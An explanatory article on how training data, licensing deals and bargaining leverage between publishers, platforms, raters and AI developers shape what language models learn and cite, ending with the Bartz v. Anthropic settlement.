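# Whose preferences AI models learn when powerful parties negotiate the data

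## How data shapes a model, and what gives a party bargaining power

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce text by predicting what comes next, and they learn to do this from data that somebody supplied: news archives, forum posts, books, computer code, and the judgements of people, paid or unpaid, who compare a model's answers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it builds its models from public information on the internet, information it gets through partnerships with third parties, and information that its users, human trainers and researchers provide.

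These suppliers have very unequal bargaining power. A newspaper group with a legal department can turn down an offer and make the refusal expensive for the developer. Someone who answered gardening questions on a forum in 2011 has no such option and may not know there is anything to refuse. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many of the people whose writing fills the web datasets never agreed to be included or even knew that they were.

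When suppliers and developers do negotiate, they mostly discuss money. But the data also affects what a model knows, which opinions it leans towards and what it refuses to do, so the terms of supply can affect whose preferences the model learns. Alignment data is material that shapes a model's behaviour, mainly example answers, human ratings and written principles. It includes licensed text where that text affects what the model says.

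### Where outside material enters

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage. The developer gives the model a huge body of text, and the model predicts each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). After each round of predictions, a procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the right continuation slightly more probable. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes the result as a system that writes fluently and has compressed and memorised a great deal of knowledge.

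Most of this text comes from the open web. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, which EU law requires, lists text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and public collections of reference works, scientific material and source code. Anthropic (2026) says the crawlers that gathered web data for Claude Opus 5 collect most kinds of publicly available material but do not bypass paywalls, password protection or CAPTCHAs. One article among billions has a tiny effect on a model, and nobody can cleanly remove it after training.

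Retrieval, unlike pretraining, does not change the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, the system searches for relevant documents and gives the model passages from them to use in its answer. This is how a chatbot can discuss an event that happened after its training ended. It also gives the supplier control that pretraining does not, since a document removed from the search index drops out of the next answer. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that pretraining and retrieval are layers of one product, because retrieval would be useless without a model that had already learned to write from publishers' text. That is a fair point about what publishers' work is worth, but publishers can still withdraw only from retrieval, not from a finished model.

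Pretraining and retrieval mainly affect what a model knows, while the later stages mainly affect its values. Values here means the positions a model takes on questions that call for judgement and the conduct it treats as acceptable. Pretraining also affects values, because web text is full of opinions that the model absorbs.

A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good replies so that it becomes more likely to produce such replies.

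Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how this stage affects a model's opinions in *Value Drifts*. They took pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved copies at intervals during training, and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested topics. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing, and its labels matched the researchers' own for 92% of the 100 answers they checked by hand.

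Training on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with the older model GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of one Llama model's answers on immigration by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all of that change happened in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and replies, barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 0.15. These shifts matched the data, since around 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Nobody had built either dataset to teach opinions about immigration. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, so a developer who trains on WildChat inherits that model's habits and, indirectly, the choices of whoever trained it.

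### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Preference data comes next. A rater, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. To turn a pile of such choices into something a computer can optimise, developers usually assume that each answer has a hidden score and that the scores govern the choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

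P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. The terms r(A) and r(B) are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power of the score, which makes every term positive and keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, raters should pick A about 73% of the time, and with scores of 3 and 1, about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

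Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* spells out an assumption behind the formula, that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Real judges break this rule. The course gives the example of academic peer review, where a decent paper starts to look mediocre when the reviewer also receives an exceptional one, and an overloaded reviewer loses patience with marginal work. Developers accept the assumption because it makes the problem manageable, since they need only one score per item instead of a separate number for every possible ordering. The formula also uses the same r for everybody, which matters when raters disagree.

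Nobody knows the scores in advance, so a developer trains a second model, the reward model, to supply them. The developer adjusts it until the formula gives a high probability to the choices that raters made. The reward model can then score answers that no human has seen, so a limited number of judgements can steer a very large amount of training.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the main model towards answers that score well. Without a constraint, the main model would drift towards strange answers that happen to score well, so developers add a penalty. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, which is normally the model after training on example answers. The smaller β is, the further the raters'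 preferences can move the model from that starting point.

Bhatia and colleagues trained their models at this stage on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that values hardly moved, though some of their results show larger shifts. With UltraFeedback, support on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO, the algorithm usually associated with RLHF, and by 0.27 under a simpler method called SimPO. Both increases exceed the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration. On abortion, support rose by only 0.05 under PPO and 0.11 under SimPO.

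The researchers' explanation for the small shifts is convincing. In these datasets, the winning and losing answers mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so a model trained on them learns about style. To test this, the researchers built an artificial dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against. When they marked the supportive answers as winners, DPO, which skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raised support on immigration by 0.53. PPO barely moved the model in either direction, which they attribute to the penalty.

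Researchers at Google DeepMind found something similar in a commercial system in 2026. They trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only on example answers, then compared them with the finished products on moral dilemmas, harmful and harmless requests, and a coding task that tempts a model to cheat. These versions behaved remarkably like the finished ones, which the team had not expected. The team does not extend the claim to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. Still, two quite different experiments suggest that whoever writes or selects the example answers has more influence over a model's values than the people who choose the better of two replies. Neither experiment separates out the influence of pretraining.

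Developers can also write down what they want. Anthropic introduced this approach as Constitutional AI. A model writes or judges answers according to a list of principles, and the results replace some of the human ratings in the training data. A single sentence in the list can affect many thousands of training examples, so its author may have more influence than a great many raters. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation for six model families from five companies, as it stood in September 2025. All of them aimed for some version of helpful, harmless and truthful. The documents often didn't make clear who had chosen those aims, and they rarely explained which aim should take priority when two conflict.

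### Leverage, and what it does to a price

Leverage is a party's ability to weaken the other side's position if they reach no agreement. The party might sue, block access, or withhold data that the other side cannot find elsewhere. A low-leverage stakeholder is a person or group that a model affects, or whose material is in its data, but who cannot weaken the developer's position by refusing a deal.

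Bargaining theory offers a simple way to work out how leverage affects a price. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of an owner who would sell a house for anything above £50,000 and a buyer who would pay up to £70,000. A sale creates a gain of £20,000, which economists call the surplus. If the two are equally patient, they will probably split the surplus equally and agree on £60,000.

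The mathematics behind the equal split comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash assumed two rational, equally skilled bargainers and set a few conditions on the outcome. They never settle on a bargain when another would leave both better off, they gain equally in a symmetrical situation, and removing options they would not have chosen does not change the result. The only bargain that meets these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each measured against having no deal. When the parties can pay each other in money, they profit equally, so each side gets what it would have had without a deal plus half the surplus.

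Suppose an AI lab wants two archives, each worth 10 to it. The lab can scrape both from the web and will do so if it gets no licence. Publisher A owns one archive and can sue. A suit would cost the lab 30, of which A would keep 20 and lawyers would get 10. Newspaper B owns the other archive, which is equally good, but cannot afford to sue.

Without a deal with A, the lab has content worth 10 but a lawsuit that costs it 30, which leaves it at 10 − 30 = −20. A has 20, so their combined total is 0. With a deal the total is 10, because the lab still gets the content and the licence fee only moves money from the lab to A. The surplus is therefore 10. A should get 20 plus half the surplus, so the price is 25. The lab ends up with 10 − 25 = −15, which is 5 better than going to court. Maximising Nash's product gives the same price. At a price p, the lab gains 30 − p and A gains p − 20 compared with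 no deal, and the product of these gains is largest at p = 25.

Without a deal, the lab has 10 and Paper B has 0. With a deal, their total is still 10, so there is no surplus to share and the price is 0.

The price of 25 does not depend on the value of the archive. If the suit costs the lab c and brings A g, the price is (c + g) / 2. An archive worth 100 would sell for the same 25, because the lab gets the content either way and is paying to be rid of the lawsuit. B may hold exactly the same copyright as A, but it lacks the means to put pressure on the lab.

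The price of 25 assumes that the lab has already copied A's archive or is certain to copy it even without a deal. A lab that had not yet copied the archive would do better to leave it alone and end up with 0 than to scrape it and end up with −20. Both sides would then have 0 without a deal, the surplus would be the full 10, and the price would fall to 5. B could also get 5 if the lab had no copy of its archive and B put the archive behind a barrier that the lab would not cross, such as the paywalls that Anthropic's crawlers respect. So the content's value does affect the price when a supplier can really withhold the content.

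Economists would also dispute the formula. Nash's first paper set aside cases in which one side can hurt the other without its consent, as a lawsuit does. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats. For some situations, Muthoo prefers a rule under which an outside option raises a party's share only if it is worth more than the party would have got anyway, and the other side then need only match it. Under that rule, A gets 20 instead of 25, and B still gets 0. Muthoo also insists that a threat counts only if the party would carry it out, so a publisher gains nothing by threatening to sue if its legal bill would exceed its winnings, however strong its case.

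The law on training models with copyrighted work is still unsettled. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two American rulings from 2025 on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that the defence did not cover books it had downloaded from pirate sites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, on very similar facts, another judge found Meta's use of pirated books fair but stressed that better evidence from the plaintiffs could have reversed the result.

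To see how such doubt affects the price, suppose that the 30 and the 20 in the invented case come from damages of 25, which A is certain to win, and legal fees of 5 on each side. If A's chance of winning drops to one half, the price also halves, to 12.5. If it drops below one in five, the suit would cost A more than it could expect to win, so A has no credible threat to sue and is in the same position as B.

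Reputation can add to a supplier's leverage. Weinberg (2024) observed that most of the large content owners in early licensing deals with AI companies held few works by the standards of a training set. But they had enough legal power to be a plausible threat and enough cultural standing to bring public pressure on a company. Both are largely independent of how much their text improves a model.

The need for fresh content, by contrast, pushes labs towards paying for what content is worth. A lab that scraped an archive in 2023 has no copy of next month's reporting, and Brookings argues that publishers have more bargaining power than they tend to use, since an AI system that deprives its sources of income will eventually get worse. But that harm comes slowly and falls on all AI companies together, while each paper needs revenue now. Patience is itself a source of bargaining power, as Muthoo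 stresses, and poor parties seldom have much of it. News licences mostly reflect a combination of these pressures.

Half the surplus may be too generous an assumption. Dai and colleagues model a market in which creators have firm property rights and a dominant AI company sets the prices. The company pays too little to elicit the best work, even when negotiating contracts costs nothing. It also underpays the most original creators the most, because it prefers material that is representative of the whole. This result is theoretical, but it gives a reason to doubt that stronger copyright alone would help paper B much.

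### Payment, presence, weight and say

The 25 that publisher A extracts is money, and it gives A no influence over how the model answers a question about immigration unless A bargains for that separately. People who discuss whether a group is "represented" in an AI system tend to confuse four things: payment (receiving money), presence (being in the data), weight (affecting what training rewards), and say (deciding the rules). A group can have some of these without the others.

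A photo library may collect a yearly fee under a licence that covers only retrieval. In that case, its pictures don't affect the model's parameters.

A newspaper has presence if its articles are in the pretraining text. Karen Rønde, who runs the Danish publishers' collective licensing body, told the Reuters Institute in 2026 that OpenAI and Google, which makes Gemini, do not dispute having trained on its members' work but will not pay for it.

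A rater whose choices feed a reward model has weight, but being in the data does not guarantee it. In Stanford's peer-review example, an AI assistant learns from a conference's past reviews. A senior professor with a light teaching load has written far more of them than a postdoc who writes reviews at midnight, so the assistant learns mostly the professor's habits unless the designers correct for volume. A rater can also have weight without having a say in which values the model is taught. Ziems and colleagues note that annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" that guide training, while project managers and clients often choose which values those judgements are supposed to express.

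The staff who draft a model's written principles can have a say without contributing any training text. A public panel could in theory have a say too, and still have little effect on the model. Suppose a panel persuades a developer to adopt a rule that its model should take clear positions on climate policy. If the developer then trains the model on example answers like those in WildChat, it will probably keep giving neutral answers.

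## Licences for news and forum content

In December 2023 Axel Springer, the German group that owns the news outlets *Welt*, *Bild*, Politico and Business Insider, became the first global publishing house to license its journalism to OpenAI. According to *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*, a summary that a user posted on OpenAI's forum, the deal let ChatGPT show summaries of selected articles from these outlets, including paywalled ones. ChatGPT would credit the source and link to the full text.

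News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times* of London, followed in 2024. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that its deal with OpenAI covers both new and past articles and is worth over $250 million. By April 2026, the same paper counted about 280 licences between rights holders and AI companies. Announcements of news partnerships typically said that the material would help train models, as BuzzStream, which sells software for publicity work, notes in *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?*

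More recent deals focus on retrieval and display. In 2025 Google arranged for the Associated Press to supply a live news feed to its Gemini app. In 2026 Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year to use its content in AI products. The same year Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, signed a deal with Amazon that pays according to use. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, describes deals that commonly let a chatbot draw on articles when answering users' questions. The contracts are confidential, so some newer ones may also include training rights, but the shift fits the labs' continuing need for fresh reporting.

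Some lawyers expect this shift to help smaller publishers. In The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says that training licences go mostly to famous names or to firms that can bundle a lot of content, while a company that relies on retrieval may need to license every news source. So far, buyers have been more selective. The Reuters Institute reported in 2026 that OpenAI appears to sign one licence per country, usually with the largest publisher. Google signs a handful more, and Amazon and Microsoft are trying out marketplaces.

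A lawsuit can also lead to a licence. Publishers have brought around a dozen claims against OpenAI since the end of 2023, and about six against Perplexity, an AI search company. Tobitt reports that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* ended its case against OpenAI in 2026 by signing a commercial agreement with the company.

### What the public deals paid

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 publicly known data deals from 2016 to 2025. News accounts for 26 of them, images for 16, academic publishing for 15, and material that ordinary users wrote or uploaded for 14. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals, Google in 6 and Perplexity in 3. The buyer is unknown in 8.

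No amount is public for 57 of the 73 deals. The disclosed amounts total $677.3 million. Only six deals mention any revenue share for the people who made the material.

The total is rough and probably far too low, because it leaves out the 57 undisclosed amounts and takes the bottom of every reported range. It also combines five years of payments to News Corp with one year of payments to Reddit. News Corp's $250 million makes up 37% of the total. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits, such as the *New York Times* case against OpenAI.

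The researchers' data doesn't fully support their conclusion that creators' royalties round to zero. Only one of the six revenue-sharing deals has a public figure, the $2,500 per book that the publisher HarperCollins offered authors. Nobody outside the deal knows how many books it covered. The other 67 entries, which mention no revenue sharing, are better evidence for that conclusion.

News licences mostly pay a lump sum. The Associated Press, for example, agreed a two-year flat fee with OpenAI in 2023. As far as the public terms show, these payments do not rise if the developer retrains on the material or earns more from it. Under Reach's deal with Amazon, by contrast, heavier use should bring Reach more money.

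The lack of a revenue share matters more for forum users, who usually write without pay, than for staff journalists. A reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, for example, has at least received a salary for the articles that News Corp licenses.

### Reddit and its users

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, is a data aggregator, a firm that holds and sells material made by many others. Google pays it $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed a licence in 2024 for an undisclosed sum. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Reddit valued its data licences at $203 million in total, under contracts that would run for two to three years. Jia and colleagues overstate this when they write that Reddit had banked the money by early 2024. They also report that Reddit had passed on nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts, which matters more here than the total.

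Reddit can charge for access to its forums because it can cut off a company's bulk access and its users write new posts every day. Reddit can sell those posts because users grant it broad reuse rights when they click to accept its terms. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned companies that quietly changing such terms to allow AI uses may be deceptive, but many platforms have changed theirs anyway.

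A single user has almost no leverage. Someone who deletes ten years of advice about broadband routers takes very little away from Google, because thousands of other people have answered the same questions. Google might notice if a hundred thousand users withdrew their posts together, but the users would have to organise first. Reddit already holds all their posts, so it has their combined bargaining power without having to organise anyone.

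Reddit users' opinions do reach people through Gemini. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected answers to questions about American home internet providers over 90 days, and Reddit alone received 13% of Gemini's citations. Google's licence may not be the reason, since Reddit is an obvious place to look for complaints about an internet provider. Either way, Gemini uses what these users write, while Reddit negotiates the terms and receives the payment.

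### The publishers without a deal

*Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths* (2026), by Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute's Center for Journalism and Liberty, divides the licensing market into three tiers. The first consists of confidential deals between AI companies and nationally or globally known publishers, which are also the publishers most able to sue.

These deals have earned publishers money but have not protected their traffic. At first, readers of AI answers clicked through to licensed publishers much more often than to others. That advantage had almost disappeared by the last quarter of 2025, as click-through rates from AI systems fell sixfold, according to Radsch's summary for Brookings. Publishers without deals still had lower rates, though theirs fell by a smaller proportion.

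Intermediaries make up the second tier. More than a dozen companies, including the startups TollBit and ProRata and the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, now detect and block AI crawlers, run marketplaces that charge per use, or divide revenue according to whose content went into an answer. This tier is easier for a small publisher to enter. ProRata had signed up more than 500 news publishers by 2024, according to Jia and colleagues' list. Radsch worries that large technology companies will buy the startups. Google's and Microsoft's AI products already reduce publishers' traffic, and both companies are building the licensing systems that publishers then turn to for income.

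The third tier contains everyone else: local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media, publishers in languages other than English, specialist outlets, and individual journalists. Radsch describes them as effectively absent from the market. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, also finds that deals go mostly to the largest companies on both sides of the Atlantic, for premium English-language journalism.

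OpenAI also has licences with publishers that work mainly in languages other than English, including *Le Monde* in France, Prisa in Spain, Schibsted in Norway and Axel Springer in Germany. All of these are very large in their home markets, which fits the pattern of one deal per country. Smaller publishers, such as a weekly paper in Sámi or the fourth-largest daily in Portugal, seem much less likely to be offered a deal.

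Radsch wants governments to introduce collective or statutory licensing. ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) predicts that, without measures like these, fewer publishers will control the supply of content and fewer AI companies will be able to buy it.

When a chatbot fails to find local journalism, its answers get worse. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions taken from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. The chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% in each of the other languages. They wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led them to English sources, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi-language outlet.

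One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbots answered 10–12% because English maritime reports gave that figure. The researchers suspect that search systems index Hindi text poorly, and part of the gap arises because BBC Hindi covers more local stories. So licensing did not cause the problem, but licences for large English-language groups won't fix it and may make English sources even easier to find.

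### Does a licence change the answers?

If licences influence what chatbots tell people, licensed outlets should appear more often in their answers. Researchers at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research tested this in *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*. Over five weeks, they collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries. Some came from the ChatGPT website and others from the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model.

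Axel Springer's welt.de and bild.de together made up about 13% of all references on the website and 2% through the API. Welt.de was the most-cited source on the website but ranked 61st through the API, while bild.de ranked fifth on the website and 158th through the API, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

This gap suggests that the licence works through retrieval. If training on Axel Springer's articles had made the model favour *Welt*, that preference would be in the model's parameters and should appear on both the website and the API. The more likely explanation is the software around the model, including which search index it uses, how it ranks the results, and what instructions OpenAI adds to the user's question. OpenAI can change all of these without retraining the model. Some doubt remains, because OpenAI has not explained the difference and the website may have used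 another version of the model.

Training can still affect retrieval indirectly, because the model writes the search queries. Chen and Koudas replayed their questions through the API and found that ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had retrieved. The search results explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, compared with 2.8% for the properties of the pages. The model also tended to include brands it already knew in its queries, so a model that learned in training that *Welt* is a major newspaper might search for it by name. The study's questions were about internet providers and business software, so the strength of this effect for news is unknown.

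A general preference for well-known German media could also explain a good part of Axel Springer's advantage on the ChatGPT website, but probably not all of it. The website favoured established outlets in general. Public broadcasters received 34.6% of references there, nearly three times their 12.2% share through the API. For the two Axel Springer sites, the share was more than six times as high on the website as through the API.

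A comparison between companies gives a similar result. The German think tank Agora used 675 prompts to ask five AI systems for current news, according to *The new gatekeepers* by the public relations agency Fink & Fuchs. ChatGPT cited welt.de more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined. Each of the other four systems cited a public broadcaster most often. If *Welt* led only because many Germans read it, it should have done better in those systems too.

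ChatGPT might cite *Welt* heavily just because OpenAI is allowed to use its articles, not because of any rule to promote it. Any system can use public broadcasters' articles, which are free online, but the Axel Springer deal lets ChatGPT use paywalled articles that other systems may not be able to read. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute made a related point to Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, when OpenAI launched its search product. He said that a licence lets OpenAI display a publisher's news without attracting another lawsuit, so he would not be surprised if the product mostly linked to partners.

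In Britain the effect of licences is harder to see. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, put 100 randomly generated news queries to four AI tools, with personalisation switched off. *The Guardian*, which has a licence with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. However, it was also the most common source in Gemini, at 53%, which an OpenAI licence can't explain. OpenAI's licence with News Corp covers *The Sun* as well, yet that paper appeared in 1% of ChatGPT's answers. With only 100 queries, small differences between outlets mean little, but the gap between these two papers is large.

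Larger audits measure how concentrated news citations are, but they have trouble separating the effect of licences from everything else that makes an outlet prominent. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed about 366,000 citations from real conversations between March and May 2025. The top 20 news outlets received 67.3% of all news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's.

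Nine of OpenAI's top ten outlets in that audit belonged to publishers that Jia and colleagues list as its licensees. The *Financial Times* received 7% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and did not make the top 20 for Google or Perplexity. This pattern suggests that licences increase citations, but the top outlet, Reuters, has no publicly known licence with OpenAI. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and 1.5% from Perplexity's. An unnamed AI company paid Reuters $22 million in 2024, so an undisclosed licence with OpenAI is possible. If there isn't one, something other than a licence raised Reuters' share by more than that of any OpenAI partner.

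The largest audit is the *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) by OtterlyAI and PressRanger, two companies that sell services to people seeking publicity. It matched 129.3 million citations from June 2026 with 91 licensing deals. On ChatGPT, news pages from OpenAI's licensees received 48% more citations per page than those from publishers without a deal. But the same publishers had a 46% advantage across all seven AI platforms in the data, so most of the 48% reflects OpenAI signing deals with popular publishers.

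The study's best comparison is of publishers that signed only with OpenAI. ChatGPT cited their pages 112% more than unlicensed pages, and the other platforms cited them 45% more on average. If the 45% measures the publishers' general popularity, ChatGPT cited them about 46% more than popularity explains (2.12 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.46). The study shows only an association, and publishers that chose OpenAI alone may differ from the rest in other ways.

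Other companies' licences seem to do much less. Publishers with a deal only with Google had no extra advantage on Google's platforms, and those with a deal only with Perplexity had an extra advantage of 6 percentage points on Perplexity. BuzzStream did not find the Associated Press in any of the Gemini results it examined, although Google had announced the live news feed. A licence lets a company use the content, but the company decides how prominent to make it.

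Even on ChatGPT, these percentages may overstate the political effect. Across all platforms, best-of lists, buying guides and product reviews received 58.8% of the citations that went to licensed publishers, while dated news articles received 5.1%. All of these studies count citations, so they don't show whether a licence affects a model's values. To test that, researchers would have to switch off search and compare the model's answers with those of a version trained without the licensed text, which only the developers can easily do.

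### Reliable sources, and the BBC's refusal

Defenders of these licences can argue that they favour good journalism. In Yang's audit, independent ratings classed 96.2% of the news sources cited by OpenAI's models as high quality, a higher share than for Google or Perplexity. Asking for more variety can lower the quality of the sources. When the Hamburg researchers asked ChatGPT for a broad mix, it cited more partisan and propaganda sites, including news-pravda.com, which has reported ties to the Russian government. Some of the addresses it gave did not exist.

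That is a good argument against variety for its own sake, but a weaker one for licences. The ratings covered only 1,283 of the 1,795 news outlets in Yang's data, and a good local paper that nobody has rated cannot count as high-quality. An AI company could also rank sources by reliability without looking at its contracts. The success of Reuters, which has no known licence from OpenAI, suggests that OpenAI may already do this to some extent.

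Users are unlikely to push for better sources. Yang examined 1,534 cases in which people chose between two answers that both cited news. People preferred longer answers, but their choices had no significant link to the quality or political leaning of the outlets.

Some important outlets are also missing by choice. IPPR did not find the BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news source, in any answer from ChatGPT or Gemini. The BBC tries to block AI companies' crawlers and has threatened Perplexity with legal action. OpenAI appears to respect the BBC's wishes, so it would be unfair to blame the company for the omission.

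Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, points out that Perplexity cited the BBC in 36% of its answers in IPPR's test, even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited the BBC in 52.5%. According to Radsch, publishers cannot keep their work out of Google's AI answers without also damaging their position in ordinary search.

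Blocking also does little to keep the BBC's facts out of the answers. Suzgun and colleagues based all their questions on BBC articles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC but answered 90.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers but got 85% right. Other websites had the same information. The BBC's refusal deprives these companies of a respected name in their citations and perhaps a few points of accuracy, which gives the BBC some leverage but not much.

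A local paper may be the only source for what its town council decided last night, so its facts can be hard to replace. But few users ask about that council, so an AI company loses very little if its chatbot can't answer them. The BBC can choose to negotiate instead of blocking crawlers, but a local paper that doesn't block them usually has to let them in for free.

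## The $1.5 billion settlement between authors and Anthropic

Few authors could negotiate a licence with an AI company by themselves, but a lawsuit that combines many small claims can give them more leverage. The largest example so far is *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In August 2024 the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, alleging that it had trained Claude on pirated copies of their books. The case ended on 20 July 2026, when a federal judge in San Francisco gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement, the largest known in a US copyright case.

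### The training claim failed and the piracy claim survived

Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files from Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), two online collections of pirated books. It had also bought and scanned millions of books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use but treated the pirated copies separately.

According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), Alsup found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving the pirated books to a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, sent to authors and publishers, describes the ruling more cautiously, as leaving the fairness of the downloads for a trial. In both accounts,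 the authors had lost on training and could bargain only over the piracy.

In July 2025 Alsup let the three authors bring a class action on behalf of everyone who owned rights in the same kinds of book. The result of a class action binds every member who does not opt out. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that a suit over one pirated book would probably cost far more in legal fees than it could win. In a class action, specialist law firms pay the costs and hope to recover them from a very large award.

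American law also offers statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The class eventually covered 482,460 books, so Anthropic could in theory have owed between $362 million and $72 billion. It settled in August 2025, four months before the trial. The $1.5 billion settlement is about four times the lower figure and 2% of the higher one.

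Many objectors called that too little. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, replied that the class could have lost at trial and received nothing. Even a victory could have led to years of appeals.

The settlement pays the same amount for every covered book, whether it is a bestseller or an obscure monograph. We would expect a flat rate if the price came from the cost of the lawsuit, as it did for publisher A in the invented bargaining case, rather than from what each book adds to a model. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), a post on a blog that warns authors about scams and bad contracts, reports that one objector wanted more money for books with a "more important function" than fiction and humour.

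### Which books qualified

A book had to meet five conditions:

1. Anthropic downloaded it from LibGen, which it stopped using in July 2021, or from PiLiMi, which it used in August 2022.
2. It had an ISBN, the standard book number, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.
3. Its owner registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication.
4. The registration came before Anthropic's download, or within three months of publication.
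5. It was on the Works List, a searchable database that the lawyers for the class compiled.

A novel published in 2012 and in LibGen by 2021 qualifies if its publisher registered it in 2014. If the publisher waited until 2019, the novel fails the five-year limit, even though the registration came before the download. A book published in June 2022 and registered at the end of August qualifies under the three-month allowance, even if Anthropic downloaded it a few weeks before it was registered.

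The lawyers gave their reasons in a *Proposed Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which they drafted for the judge to sign. US courts presume that a copyright is valid if the owner registered it within five years of publication, and owners who register too late cannot claim statutory damages. The ISBN or ASIN let the lawyers match a pirated file to its registration, since matching by title and author alone would have been expensive and prone to error. The Works List defined exactly which claims the owners were giving up.

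Under these rules, the list counted 40 of one author's novels as a single work, although Anthropic had downloaded all of them. She said at the final hearing in May 2026 that one group registration covered all 40, according to Courthouse News' *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement*. Contributors to anthologies will probably get nothing, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), because the publisher's registration usually covers only the collection as a whole.

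Some authors lost out because their publisher had never filed the registration their contract required. Macmillan admitted this was largely its own mistake and promised to pay its affected authors what the settlement would have paid them. Writer Beware knew of no other publisher that had done the same.

### How seven million files became 482,460 books

About three million of the seven million files were duplicates, according to the court's notice, which leaves roughly four million distinct works. The settlement covers 482,460 of these, or about 12%. Duplicates account for 46% of the drop from seven million to 482,460. The remaining files were excluded mostly for missing or late registration, though some were empty, corrupted or incomplete. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* puts the share of works that owners had claimed by May 2026 at about 7%, but it counts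 duplicates as separate works.

Around 2.5 million of the four million distinct works were in languages other than English. Most of those were unregistered, as were many of the 1.5 million English works. The conditions excluded about 3.5 million distinct works. The notice doesn't give their languages, but its totals imply that 71% were not in English if all the covered books are in English. If none of the covered books are, which is very unlikely, the share is 57%. The true figure is probably close to 71%, because few owners of non-English works register them in the United States.

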